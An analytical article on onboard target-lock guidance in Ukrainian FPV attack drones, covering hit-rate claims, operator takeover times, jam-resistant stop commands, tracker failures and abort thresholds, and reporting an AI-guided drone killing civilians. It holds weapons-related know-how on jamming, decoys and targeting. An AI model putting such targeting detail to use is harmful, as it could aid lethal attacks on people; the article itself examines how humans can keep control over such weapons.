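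Use of onboard target lock was still limited in 2024. A Reuters report of 1 November 2024, published in the Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, counted several dozen Ukrainian products. Deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko said that forces were using them selectively, in special operations. One company, NORDA Dynamics, had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software and delivered over 10,000. Ukraine put its production capacity at 4 million drones a year, so the units sold would have equipped less than 0.4% of a year's output at full capacity.

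Cheap add-on modules made wider use practical. Manufacturers can fit the TFL-1, a camera and small computer board, in place of an FPV's usual front camera. It costs $50 to $100 and guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan. The 58th Brigade had used it since March 2025, the brigade's commander told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. By November 2025, the defence ministry had certified it and about 20 brigades were using it.

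Other companies sell comparable modules. ZIR's is about the size of a bar of soap, and the company says it can lock on from a kilometre away and hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h. Fitting the module to a new type of drone requires manual adjustments, which can take from several weeks to a month.

By mid-2026, target lock was a routine purchase. In July, 24 Канал reported that the state had approved the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV with a built-in TFL-1, for military use and public procurement. Its operator can lock on to a target from up to a kilometre away, twice the distance in the earlier reports. DroneXL (2026) cites reporting that Ukrainian factories fit tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. According to ForUA, the defence ministry said in August that its online marketplace offered 46 products with AI or machine vision, and that the ministry wanted such technology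 on every drone at the front.

The technology has also spread beyond ordinary FPVs. LB.ua reported in October that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had used Bumblebee drones from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, with AI that picks out a target and guides the drone to it. The Hornet uses onboard guidance much further from the front. France 24 examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 km behind the line, according to Modern Ghana, which republished the analysis.

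### Five drones per hit, or one and a quarter

It is fairly clear that target lock can work, but it is harder to establish how much it helps, because most of the figures come from people who make or sell it.

The best-known claim comes from Azhnyuk, the company's founder, who told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results with the company's products. The article is undated but was probably published in autumn 2025, since it refers to an August interview with Ukraine's commander-in-chief.

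If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by that chance:

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 drones per hit

1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 drones per hit

A brigade that used 100 drones to get 20 hits would now need 25. At $400 a drone, the cost per hit would fall from $2,000 to $625, including a $100 module on every drone.

In this example the module adds a quarter to the price of the drone, so it pays for itself if the hit rate rises by a quarter, from 20% to 25%, which is far short of 80%. The ministry could therefore be right to buy these modules in bulk even if the 80% figure is badly wrong, so its purchases are weak evidence for that figure.

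In a March 2025 report, CSIS gives a similar rise, from 10–20% to 70–80%, and says this makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That ratio fits only a starting rate of about 20%, since a rise from 10% to 80% is eightfold. CSIS also says that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, which implies yet another ratio. These figures look like rounded impressions from the dozens of interviews behind the report, many with manufacturers. CSIS doesn't specify a unit, a period or a number of flights for the finding.

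CSIS also credits the improvement to "autonomous navigation", which covers more than target lock. It says the VGI-9's cruise mode for crossing jammed areas significantly increases the chance of success on its own, so some of the improvement may not come from target lock.

In July 2024, a Ukrainian official had already told Reuters that FPVs with AI could reach hit rates of around 80%. The official put the rate at the time at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, but the operators who spoke to CSIS gave 30–50% as the rate for highly skilled pilots only. If the official was right about most units, a rise to 80% would roughly double their hit rate, much less than the fourfold rise in Azhnyuk's brigade.

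The Fourth Law's own estimates have varied too. dev.ua reported a claim of two to three times in June 2025. A month later, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) gave two to five times, at 10 to 20% higher cost. By July 2026 the developers claimed two to four times, but 24 Канал noted that these were manufacturers' estimates with no details of how they had been tested.

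A multiplier is hard to interpret without the starting hit rate. A fivefold increase is possible only from a rate of 20% or less. Jajcay's team hit its targets on 43% of the sorties it flew by hand, so no technology could have multiplied its hit rate by even two and a half.

Endorsements from users have similar limits. Oleksiy Babenko, whose company Vyriy builds FPVs, told UNITED24 Media that Vyriy had tested the TFL-1 and expected more successful strikes within a month, but this was a business partner's forecast. The 58th Brigade's commander said the system really worked but gave no numbers, and the comment appeared in an article about The Fourth Law's fundraising.

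The TFL-1 module did worse in one pilot's account of combat than in another unit's trials. The Nemesis Brigade bought 100 of the modules, and a pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded, according to Velhan. In the other unit's trials, all of the first 10 launches hit their targets, including some in places that radio signals couldn't reach.

Both samples are small, and a system with a true hit rate anywhere from about 30% to 70% could plausibly produce 10 hits in 20. Even so, the drop from 10 hits in 10 to 10 in 20 is unlikely to be chance alone, and probably reflects the difference between trials and combat.

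| Hit rate | Where the figure comes from | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | New pilots, according to the official in the Christian Science Monitor report | 10 |
| 20% | Azhnyuk's brigade before the TFL-1, in The Kyiv Independent | 5 |
| 43% | Jajcay's team, flying by hand | 2.3 |
| About 50% | Nemesis Brigade's first 20 strikes with the TFL-1, in Velhan | 2 |
| 80% | Azhnyuk's brigade with the TFL-1, in The Kyiv Independent | 1.25 |

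On these numbers, Nemesis with target lock did only slightly better than Jajcay's team without it. The two units fought in different places against different jamming and may have counted results differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the lock barely helps. For the same reasons, Azhnyuk's 80% can't be reliably compared with anyone else's 20%.

### What counts as a hit

Jajcay counted a sortie as successful if the drone hit the right target and exploded. CSIS uses a looser standard, saying that current guidance lands drones within a "reasonable impact radius", so they probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the weak point. A strike on a tank's thick front armour might count as a hit yet leave the tank working.

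The hit rate also depends on whether it is counted per launch or per lock. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 48 of those hit. Its hit rate is 80% per lock and 48% per launch. Azhnyuk's figure and Jazz's could both be accurate for the same module if one is per lock and the other per launch, though neither account makes clear which rate it gives.

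An 80% success rate per launch would be extraordinary. Jamming and interference from both sides ruined about 37% of the sorties in Jajcay's sample. If target lock had saved all those drones and each had then hit its target and exploded, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 80%. But some of them must have lost the link before the pilot had a target to mark, and target lock can't save those drones or fix a dud charge.

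A drone that loses its link before impact can't show the crew whether it hit, so they depend on a reconnaissance drone to confirm the strike. Dmytro Vovchuk, NORDA's chief operating officer, told Reuters that confirmation wasn't always possible because of the heavy jamming around valuable targets. He said the company's systems had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets. Unconfirmed strikes could make a unit's hit rate too high or too low, depending on whether the unit counts them as hits, as misses or not at all.

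A proper comparison would use the same crews, drones and kinds of target over the same weeks, with the lock available on a random half of the flights. The unit would count every launch and confirm results the same way for both halves. None of the published figures comes from such a trial. A before-and-after comparison within one brigade can also reflect better cameras, more experienced pilots or a change in Russian jamming.

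Units may also choose different targets once they have the technology, so an average hit rate could hide some of its benefit. Mex recalled a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said it would have been impossible without the guidance. This is one pilot's account of one strike, and Pavlov and Hunder give no hit rate. Vovchuk likewise said NORDA's system allowed strikes on jammer-protected targets that hadn't previously been worth the cost. If a crew starts attacking such targets and hits half of them, its hit rate might fall even though it is doing much more damage.

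### What the sceptics found, and a common test

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI-guided drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones with longer ranges, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise anything at 500 metres. The camera limit is plausible, because a truck at that distance takes up only about four pixels in the earlier example.

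In summer 2024, the head of another Ukrainian manufacturer complained about weak guidance algorithms and the placement of Russian jammers. Many jammers were along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones had trouble keeping their link soon after launch. Target lock cannot help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target, so it is most useful when jamming is concentrated around the target.

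Bondar also suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. This deserves some weight because Bondar wrote the CSIS report containing the 70–80% figure and knows the industry's claims well. Companies' figures may be accurate, but their incentive to sell makes them more likely to publicise their best brigade than their average one.

The institute's judgement about scale is now out of date, and a government test has since addressed some of the technical complaints. On 8 September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced the results of the first large test of target lock with a single scenario and common criteria. Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026) describes the test, in which seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it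 with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and were recommended for procurement.

Two out of three is a lenient standard for any one company. A system that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits only 20% of the time still has about a 10% chance. The combined result is more informative, because if all seven systems had a true hit rate of 50%, six or more would pass only about once in 16 such tests. So most of these systems probably hit moving vehicles on the range well over half the time, from a distance at which the institute's manufacturer had said FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target.

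However, the test mostly measured what happens after the lock. The drones flew only 2 km, while many crews fly 10 km or more. The published scenario doesn't include jamming, and no pilots flew by hand for comparison. The drones were also fairly large multirotors, which had to carry at least 2 kg. The test therefore doesn't show how many drones get far enough to lock on in combat, which was the manufacturer's other complaint.

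The ministry also announced that the number of hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year. This is good evidence that the army was using the technology much more. It doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because ten times as many drones with an unchanged hit rate would produce the same increase.

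## Why control cannot be handed back in the last seconds

To take over a drone diving under target lock, an operator needs a working command channel, a current picture, enough time to understand it and act, and a drone that can still change course. The operator needs all four at once, and any one can fail on its own.

A jammer beside the target can block the pilot's commands while the video still gets through. The video can also fail on its own, by breaking up or arriving late. Some pilots told CSIS of two-second delays, which at 100 km/h put the drone 56 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it. Even with a perfect link over fibre-optic cable, a pilot can't do much half a second before impact.

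How late a drone can change course depends mostly on physics. A quadcopter that tilts far enough to accelerate sideways at 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as gravity, needs about a second to move five metres off its line. In that second it flies 28 metres at 100 km/h, or 42 metres at 150 km/h. A command that arrives any later may only change which part of a truck the drone hits. Five metres is also a small margin, because a fragmentation charge can kill a person at that distance.

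The pilot also needs a software switch that releases the lock. Without one, the pilot may be able to nudge the aim but cannot take over, however good the link is.

### The time budget

The time the TFL-1 takes to fly its 400 to 500 metres depends on its attack speed. DroneXL reports that the Kolibri 10 Advance can lock onto a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, so it must fly faster than that to catch one driving away. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns* gives a higher range, but for satellite-linked drones rather than ordinary FPVs. Because of these shutdowns, a satellite-linked drone could lose its operator by speeding up in the dive, even with no jammer nearby. Speeds of 100 and 150 km/h are therefore reasonable assumptions for a worked example, but they aren't measurements of FPV attacks.

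At 100 km/h a drone covers 27.8 metres a second, and at 150 km/h it covers 41.7. Against a stationary target, that leaves the following times:

| Distance to target | Time left at 100 km/h | Time left at 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 24 s |
| 500 m | 18 s | 12 s |
| 400 m | 14.4 s | 9.6 s |
| 200 m | 7.2 s | 4.8 s |
| 80 m | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
| 28 m | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |

The time left before impact depends heavily on how the target is moving. If a truck is driving away at 80 km/h, a drone chasing it at 100 km/h closes the gap at only 20 km/h, so it would need three minutes to close 1,000 metres. If the truck were driving towards the drone, the same gap would close in 20 seconds.

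### How quickly people take over

The best measurements of how fast people take over from automation come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself, often while the participant reads or watches a video. Then an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

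The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment whose 60-second countdown gave drivers little reason to hurry. In urgent situations, mostly those with a collision eight seconds away or less, the mean was 2.25 seconds and the standard deviation 0.81.

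Those standard deviations describe how much the averages differ from one another, which understates how much individual drivers differ. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers typically take far longer than the average. In one experiment they cite, young drivers in medium traffic with no other task took an average of 3.32 seconds to take control. The standard deviation was 1.44 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed almost five seconds.

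Takeover time also measures only how long a driver takes to begin responding. Researchers commonly stop timing when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. A driver can do either without understanding the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings.

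Drivers also need time after they take control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same three researchers as the review, tested this in a simulator. The 57 participants travelled at 100 km/h, and an alarm sounded seven seconds before they would have reached a crash ahead. They did best, and felt safest, when five or six seconds remained after they had regained control. But everyone got the same seven seconds, so those with five or six seconds left had reacted within a second or two. They may have been better drivers, so I would not treat five seconds as a minimum.

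Data from real roads also show that danger can keep rising after a human takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers by drivers who were supervising driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of those cases the cars came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they had control, and a drone at 100 km/h flies 33 metres in that time.

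In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the driving system disengaged. Drivers can do this because the pedals and wheel are within reach. A drone pilot cannot take over once jamming cuts the link, because the control stick works only through that link.

### Why a drone operator's task differs

A drone pilot has some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. The pilot was flying by video until the lock and is probably still watching, whereas many of the drivers were reading or watching a film. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers who had to monitor the road took over in 2.14 seconds on average, against 2.80 for those who didn't. Goggles may also help, since Mutzenich (2022) found in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that people watching driving videos made faster and more accurate choices with a head-mounted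 display than with a screen.

However, Mutzenich expects remote operators to have a poorer grasp of the situation than someone inside the vehicle, and the drone pilot's picture may be late or broken. The pilot also has a harder decision, because he or she must judge whether the object ahead is the right target, whereas a driver who sees an obstacle already knows not to hit it, and braking is usually a sensible first response.

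A car can also stop and wait for help, which a diving FPV drone cannot do. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a process in which the car first brings itself to a safe state, most likely a standstill, and only then passes control to a remote operator.

*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) tested a situation closer to the drone pilot's. In an online study, 400 participants watched videos of simulated drones that ran into problems such as strong wind or a damaged propeller. Participants had a ten-second alert and then up to seven seconds to choose among six responses. A drone at 100 km/h takes about the same time, 17 seconds in total, to fly its last 470 metres.

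With only beeps as a warning, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. Highlighted icons and a spoken explanation raised this to 57%. The participants were untrained and the problems deliberately difficult, so military crews should do better. Only about 3% of trials ended because the participant ran out of time, so most of the mistakes came from people who had answered in time.

### Where time becomes the obstacle

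A takeover that spares the target needs roughly 3.3 seconds at minimum, which is the 2.25 seconds that drivers averaged in urgent situations plus the one-second swerve. In that time the drone flies about 90 metres at 100 km/h and 135 metres at 150 km/h. If the operator first needs seven seconds to understand the scene, the distances are about 220 and 330 metres.

All of these distances are shorter than the 400 to 500 metres over which the TFL-1 guides the drone, so an operator with a working link would usually have time to take over at the start of the terminal phase. Over most of that distance, the missing link prevents a takeover, not the speed of the attack, as is commonly thought. Near impact, the attack is too fast for a human to take over. If the link returns when the drone is 80 metres out at 100 km/h, 2.9 seconds remain, and an average driver's urgent response would be too slow.

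The operator may also be unable to tell an ambulance from an army truck until it is nearly too late to act. With the low-resolution camera in the earlier example, a six-metre truck is about 11 pixels long at 200 metres, seven seconds before impact. At 100 metres, 3.6 seconds before impact, it is about 22 pixels long.

### A picture without commands, and a link that flickers

When video still reaches the pilot but commands no longer reach the drone, the pilot cannot correct a mistake, even after recognising it with ten seconds left. The pilot may not notice at first that commands are failing, because a drone under target lock is meant to fly without them.

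An intermittent link is harder to judge because the operator's connection comes and goes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a strike by Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade in which the link was spotty but the lock held. In the intercepted footage that Euromaidan Press reported, the drone locked on about six seconds after the targeting menu appeared. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. This is only one clip, and the pilot was choosing a target rather than calling off an attack, but it suggests that even an operator who is already watching may need several seconds of usable link to act.

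Software that automatically returned control whenever the signal came back could make matters worse. If the link recovered for half a second and dropped again, the drone would have switched to an operator who had barely seen a picture, and nobody would be steering. It is safer for the lock to stay on until the operator deliberately releases it, so a brief recovery of the link gives the operator a chance to act but not control of the drone.

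### Would a stop command get through?

An operator who only wants to end the attack doesn't have to fly the drone. In the most comparable experiment in Zhang and colleagues' review, participants braked when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, taking 0.87 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.24). If the drone then needed a second to swerve, ending the attack would take about 1.9 seconds, or 52 metres at 100 km/h, compared with 90 metres for a takeover. If the command disarmed the warhead instead, the drone wouldn't need to swerve, and 24 metres might be enough.

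At 80 metres from the target, the drone is 2.9 seconds from impact, and a stop command could still work if the operator had already decided to send it. The participants in the stop-sign experiment had nothing to decide. If the operator has to find the reason for stopping in a reconnaissance feed that runs three seconds late, the drone will hit before the feed shows it at 80 metres.

A stop command also works much better than steering over an intermittent link. If a radio sends 50 commands a second and only 5% get through, the pilot has two or three working commands a second, too few to steer a dive. But if the radio repeats "stop" for one second, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the losses are scattered at random. In a blackout that lasts the whole second, no copy arrives.

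Engineers could help the stop signal get through steady jamming by sending it slowly. If an ordinary command link carries 5,000 bits a second and the stop signal is a 50-bit code spread over one second, each bit of the code lasts 100 times as long as an ordinary bit. The receiver collects 100 times as much energy from it and can tolerate roughly 100 times as much jamming. Because jamming weakens with the square of distance, the drone can get ten times closer to the jammer before the signal fails.

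In the earlier example of a frequency-hopping radio, with equally powerful transmitters and the operator 10 km away, the jamming matches the ordinary command signal when the drone is about 1.5 km from the target. The slow stop signal would still get through until the drone was about 150 metres away. That would cover most of the terminal phase, but a jammer ten times as powerful would block the stop signal from almost 500 metres, about where the lock begins. The slow signal would also make up for the 20 dB that a drone can lose by descending from 50 metres to 5, but probably not for the loss when a hill blocks the link.

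The enemy would want to send the stop signal too, so each drone would need its own secret code, preferably a new one for every flight so that nobody could record a code and reuse it. A 50-bit code has about a million billion possible values, which makes guessing impractical.

Requiring a stop command is therefore more realistic than requiring that an operator be able to take over. A stop command still can't guarantee that a human can end the attack, because a strong enough jammer or a large enough obstacle would block it too.

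### One operator, several drones

An operator overseeing several drones can run out of time even if every link is perfect. Three drones that lock onto separate targets 500 metres away, at the same moment and at 100 km/h, all hit 18 seconds later. An operator who needs seven seconds to understand each picture would need 21 seconds to check all three, so the third drone would hit before the operator had finished checking its target. Launching the drones 20 seconds apart would solve this but give the enemy more warning.

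Alerts could direct the operator's attention to the drone that needs it, but much of the research on such alerts concerns vehicles that can stop and wait. In *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, Bogg and Birrell tested an alert that appeared ten seconds after a car had stopped. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time.

The operator of three well-connected drones could intervene but may be too slow. An army can address this by assigning fewer drones to each operator, locking on from further away, slowing the approach or training crews in takeovers. Practice helped in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, where people took over about a second faster the second time. If the operator's commands don't reach the drone, only a better link or different onboard programming would change the outcome.

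An operator who has both the link and the time may still choose to strike. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026) describes an FPV attack that Russian military channels celebrated as the killing of enemy forces, until independent monitors realised that the target was a young civilian. Fifteen seconds is about as long as a locked drone takes to fly its last 400 metres at 100 km/h. That pilot could have turned the drone away during those seconds, but once a drone has locked on and lost contact, the last human decision is the one the operator made before the link failed.

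## What the drone does when the lock is wrong or lost

After a locked drone loses its operator link, the attack can go wrong in three ways. The software can lose the target. It can drift onto another object while still reporting a good lock. Or it can stay on the right object when the attack should no longer happen, because civilians have walked up to a targeted truck or the soldiers beside it have raised their hands.

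Without an operator link, only the software can detect a wrong or lost lock. Its main evidence is a confidence score, which usually measures how well the best match in the picture fits the stored description of the target. The score doesn't measure whether the match is the original target, or whether anyone should still attack it.

### When the target disappears

Trees often make a drone lose its lock. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that forests can confuse the software, and that it was most useful once a target was already burning and easy to see. A pilot from another brigade said it worked poorly on vehicles on uneven ground. The commander of the Typhoon drone unit found that a target had to stand out clearly from its background, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a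 summary of a Forbes article from late 2024. Summer conditions and the low-resolution cameras on most FPVs made this harder. These accounts predate the September 2026 test, in which six of seven systems passed against moving vehicles, so newer software probably works better, at least on a range.

A drop in the score may mean that the software has lost the truck, or just that one frame was blurred. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, propose a monitor that accumulates evidence over many frames. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it, at every frame, by:

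1 + rate × (tolerance − score)

The monitor raises an alert when the total reaches 10, which keeps the chance of a false alarm during a video to at most 10%. With a tolerance of 0.5, the fastest rate the method allows is 1. If the score falls to 0.2, each frame multiplies the total by 1.3, and the alert comes after nine frames, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. If a bush matches the truck with a score of 0.45, each frame multiplies the total by only 1.05. The alert then takes 48 frames, or 1.6 seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h flies 44 metres.

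On two standard collections of test videos, the average delay was between 26 and 57 frames, or 0.9 to 1.9 seconds. On a third, where objects moved more slowly, it was almost six seconds. In these tests, the researchers gave the monitor the object's true position, which a drone wouldn't have. Even with that help, a drone that needs another second to swerve would have to lose its target about 50 to 80 metres away for a typical alert to be useful.

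### When a similar object takes over

If the marked truck passes behind a tree just as an identical truck drives out from the other side, the second truck becomes the best match, and a very good one. *Transforming Model Prediction for Tracking* (2022) reports failures like this, in which the tracker started following a lookalike instead of detecting that the target was hidden.

Software that keeps track of lookalikes can fail too. *Learning Target Candidate Association to Keep Track of What Not to Track* (2021) describes one such tracker. In one video, it correctly registered that the target had vanished, but a lookalike scored so highly that the tracker switched to it. It stayed on the lookalike even after a candidate for the real target reappeared.

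Trackers have improved a good deal since then. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, collected 180 videos with many lookalikes. Their own tracker stayed on the target in 94% of frames, compared with 89% for SAM2.1, the model it builds on, and between 68% and 85% for seven older trackers.

These figures are shares of frames, so a drone whose tracker is right 94% of the time still hits the wrong truck if the errors come at the end. A good average can also include a very long failure. In a test of drones tracking targets at sea, *Continuous Marine Tracking via Autonomous UAV Handoff* (2025) found that a tracker with good accuracy scores was off its target for 511 frames in a row. At 30 frames a second that is 17 seconds, nearly the whole of a 500-metre attack at 100 km/h.

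The confidence score often misses this error because the wrong object can be an excellent match. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues warn that such scores "can remain deceptively high" after a tracker has drifted. In one of their videos, the tracker lost a fast-moving sheep, but its best-match score stayed high and the monitor using that score never raised an alert. If the second truck scores 0.8 against a tolerance of 0.5, the total in the formula cannot grow, however long the drone follows that truck. The score helps less when vehicles look more alike, so it is least useful in a convoy.

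However, there may be a warning just before the switch. In *BihoT* (2024), a study of tracking camouflaged objects, a lookalike near the target produced several strong matches in the picture at once, and a confidence measure that accounts for competing matches fell. Videnović and colleagues found that shortly before SAM2.1 failed, the lookalike was already among its alternative outputs. Software can act on that ambiguity while both objects are in view. Once the target has left the picture, only one good match remains and the confidence score may recover.

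Object recognition can also produce a confident mistake without any second vehicle. Volkov said that puddles with a metallic sheen could pass for vehicles.

### When the right object is no longer a target

The Russian infantryman who raised his hands in June 2025 survived because a pilot was watching. A tracker locked onto him and working perfectly would have kept its box on him, and the drone would have killed him. The tracking score might have dipped because raised arms change a person's outline, but the software would have treated that as a tracking problem and updated its description of him.

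Decoys exploit the same limitation. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian forces were putting mannequins in trenches. If a pilot marks a mannequin, the lock will follow it. CSIS, however, says that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided its developers keep retraining it on new battlefield data. Which side is ahead probably changes from month to month. A drone wasted on a mannequin in an empty trench is a much smaller problem than one that reaches a truck with civilians around it.

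The software would have few pixels from which to detect those civilians. With the low-resolution camera in the earlier examples, a standing adult is about six pixels tall at 100 metres and 12 at 50 metres, which is 1.8 seconds before impact at 100 km/h. The software would also have to recognise them as civilians, and much larger systems get this wrong. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) describes tests by the American company Vals AI in which leading AI systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. The tests used general-purpose systems and an AI-generated image, so they are only indirect evidence about a small network trained for drones, but they suggest that a faster onboard computer wouldn't be enough.

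A cruder check might work better. The software could count the people near the target when the pilot locks on, and abort if the number rises. The software wouldn't need to tell a soldier from a civilian, but it would need a better camera. It would also abort when more enemy soldiers arrived, which an army might not accept.

### What the drone can do on its own

A drone that loses its lock can most simply continue on its last course. This works quite well against a bunker. If the drone is 100 metres away and its heading is two degrees off, it misses by 3.5 metres. At 100 km/h, the drone covers that 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, while a truck crossing its path at 50 km/h moves 50 metres, so the drone has to predict where the truck will be. The *BihoT* tracker makes such a prediction when its confidence falls, but any prediction gets worse the longer the target stays hidden.

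Any armed drone that keeps flying without a target has to come down somewhere, which is dangerous in populated areas. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reported an adviser to Ukraine's president as saying that Russian drones knocked off target now strike wherever they happen to be. Those drones are weapons for attacking cities rather than FPVs.

The drone could **climb to regain the link**. If trees blocked the signal, rising above them may restore it within a few seconds, and the operator can then decide what to do. Climbing helps much less against a jammer beside the target, because the drone stays close to the jammer and may have a clearer line of sight to it. The drone would have to fly away as well as up. It would also be easier to shoot, and it might not have enough battery for a second approach.

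The software could also **search again** for the target, though lookalikes make this harder. *EdgeDAM* (2026) presents a tracker for mobile devices. With one or two horses in the scene, the tracker found the right one again all three times something hid it. With three horses and the same settings, it succeeded two times out of three. Three attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but the problem applies beyond this test because every extra lookalike is another candidate.

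A drone tracking a target must also decide where to look. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) reports tests of three systems on a small drone. When the target stayed hidden, one system stopped and another planned a route the wrong way around the obstacle. The third did better, but its software ran on a powerful graphics processor on the ground and sent commands to the drone over a network. A jammed FPV would have to do the same processing on its own small computer.

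Searching can succeed if the drone has time. In a test described by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred a D4 attack drone's camera and put the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself and reached the practice target, a car. An FPV usually can't stay in the air that long. A long search also raises the chance that the software will lock onto the wrong car. Whether finding a target again amounts to choosing a new one is a separate question.

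If the drone abandons the attack, it can **turn away and crash**. A basic FPV without satellite navigation or a map can't reliably identify a safe place to crash, so the crew would have to give it instructions beforehand, such as to fly in a set compass direction or to a field they had checked. Some cheap drones lack the sensors to follow even those instructions.

Finally, the drone can **disarm the warhead**. This takes very little time and needs no safe place, but the software must be able to switch off the fuze after the crew has armed it. The impact is still dangerous, because a three-kilogram drone at 100 km/h hits as hard as the same weight dropped from about 39 metres. The drone may also leave explosives on the ground for someone to find.

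The drone can do none of these things without a trigger. If its lock has drifted to the wrong truck but the tracking score is still high, it continues the attack.

### Why it doesn't just fly home

Consumer camera drones commonly respond to a lost link by flying back to where they took off and landing. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (Gallo, 2023) describes autonomous aircraft as continuing their preloaded mission until the flight ends or communications return. Both responses are sensible for an unarmed aircraft photographing fields, but an attack drone that continues its mission explodes at the end.

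Returning is also worse for an armed drone. It would carry a live charge over friendly troops, who might mistake it for an enemy drone and shoot at it. It could also lead enemy observers to the crew. Many FPVs couldn't find their way back without a pilot, and one sent 10 km out may not have enough battery to return. If the drone did get back, someone would still have to approach it and make the charge safe.

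Landing near the target avoids the flight home but leaves the explosive and the guidance module to the enemy. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a similar Russian loss, an FPV that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region before it had locked on. A Ukrainian commander published a detailed analysis of its guidance system.

The main reason for an FPV to abort is to avoid hitting the wrong thing. Returning saves little compared with an ordinary aircraft, because an FPV costs a few hundred dollars and its crew never expected it back.

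### How sure is sure enough

That reason can be turned into a rule. Let p be the probability that the drone will hit a correct target, V the value of a correct hit and H the harm of a wrong one, with both measured relative to aborting. On average, continuing is worth:

pV − (1 − p)H

Aborting is worth zero, so the drone should continue only when:

p > H / (V + H)

If a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a correct hit is good, the threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.9. Other ratios give these thresholds:

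| Harm of a wrong hit, compared with the value of a correct one | Continue only if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

The rule suggests that using a single threshold for every mission would be a mistake. On a road that only military vehicles use, a lock that drifts to the next truck may do no harm, and the drone should nearly always continue. In a town, a wrong hit could kill several people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. H would have to cover deaths like these, although this was not a case of target lock going wrong, because no operator chose the drone's target.

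The threshold also depends on what happens to a drone after it aborts. Suppose V is 1 and H is 9, but a drone that aborts is likely to be captured, which counts as a loss of 1. Compared with aborting, a correct hit is now a gain of 2 and a wrong one a loss of 8, so the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8. An army that worries about capture has a reason to program its drones to abort less often.

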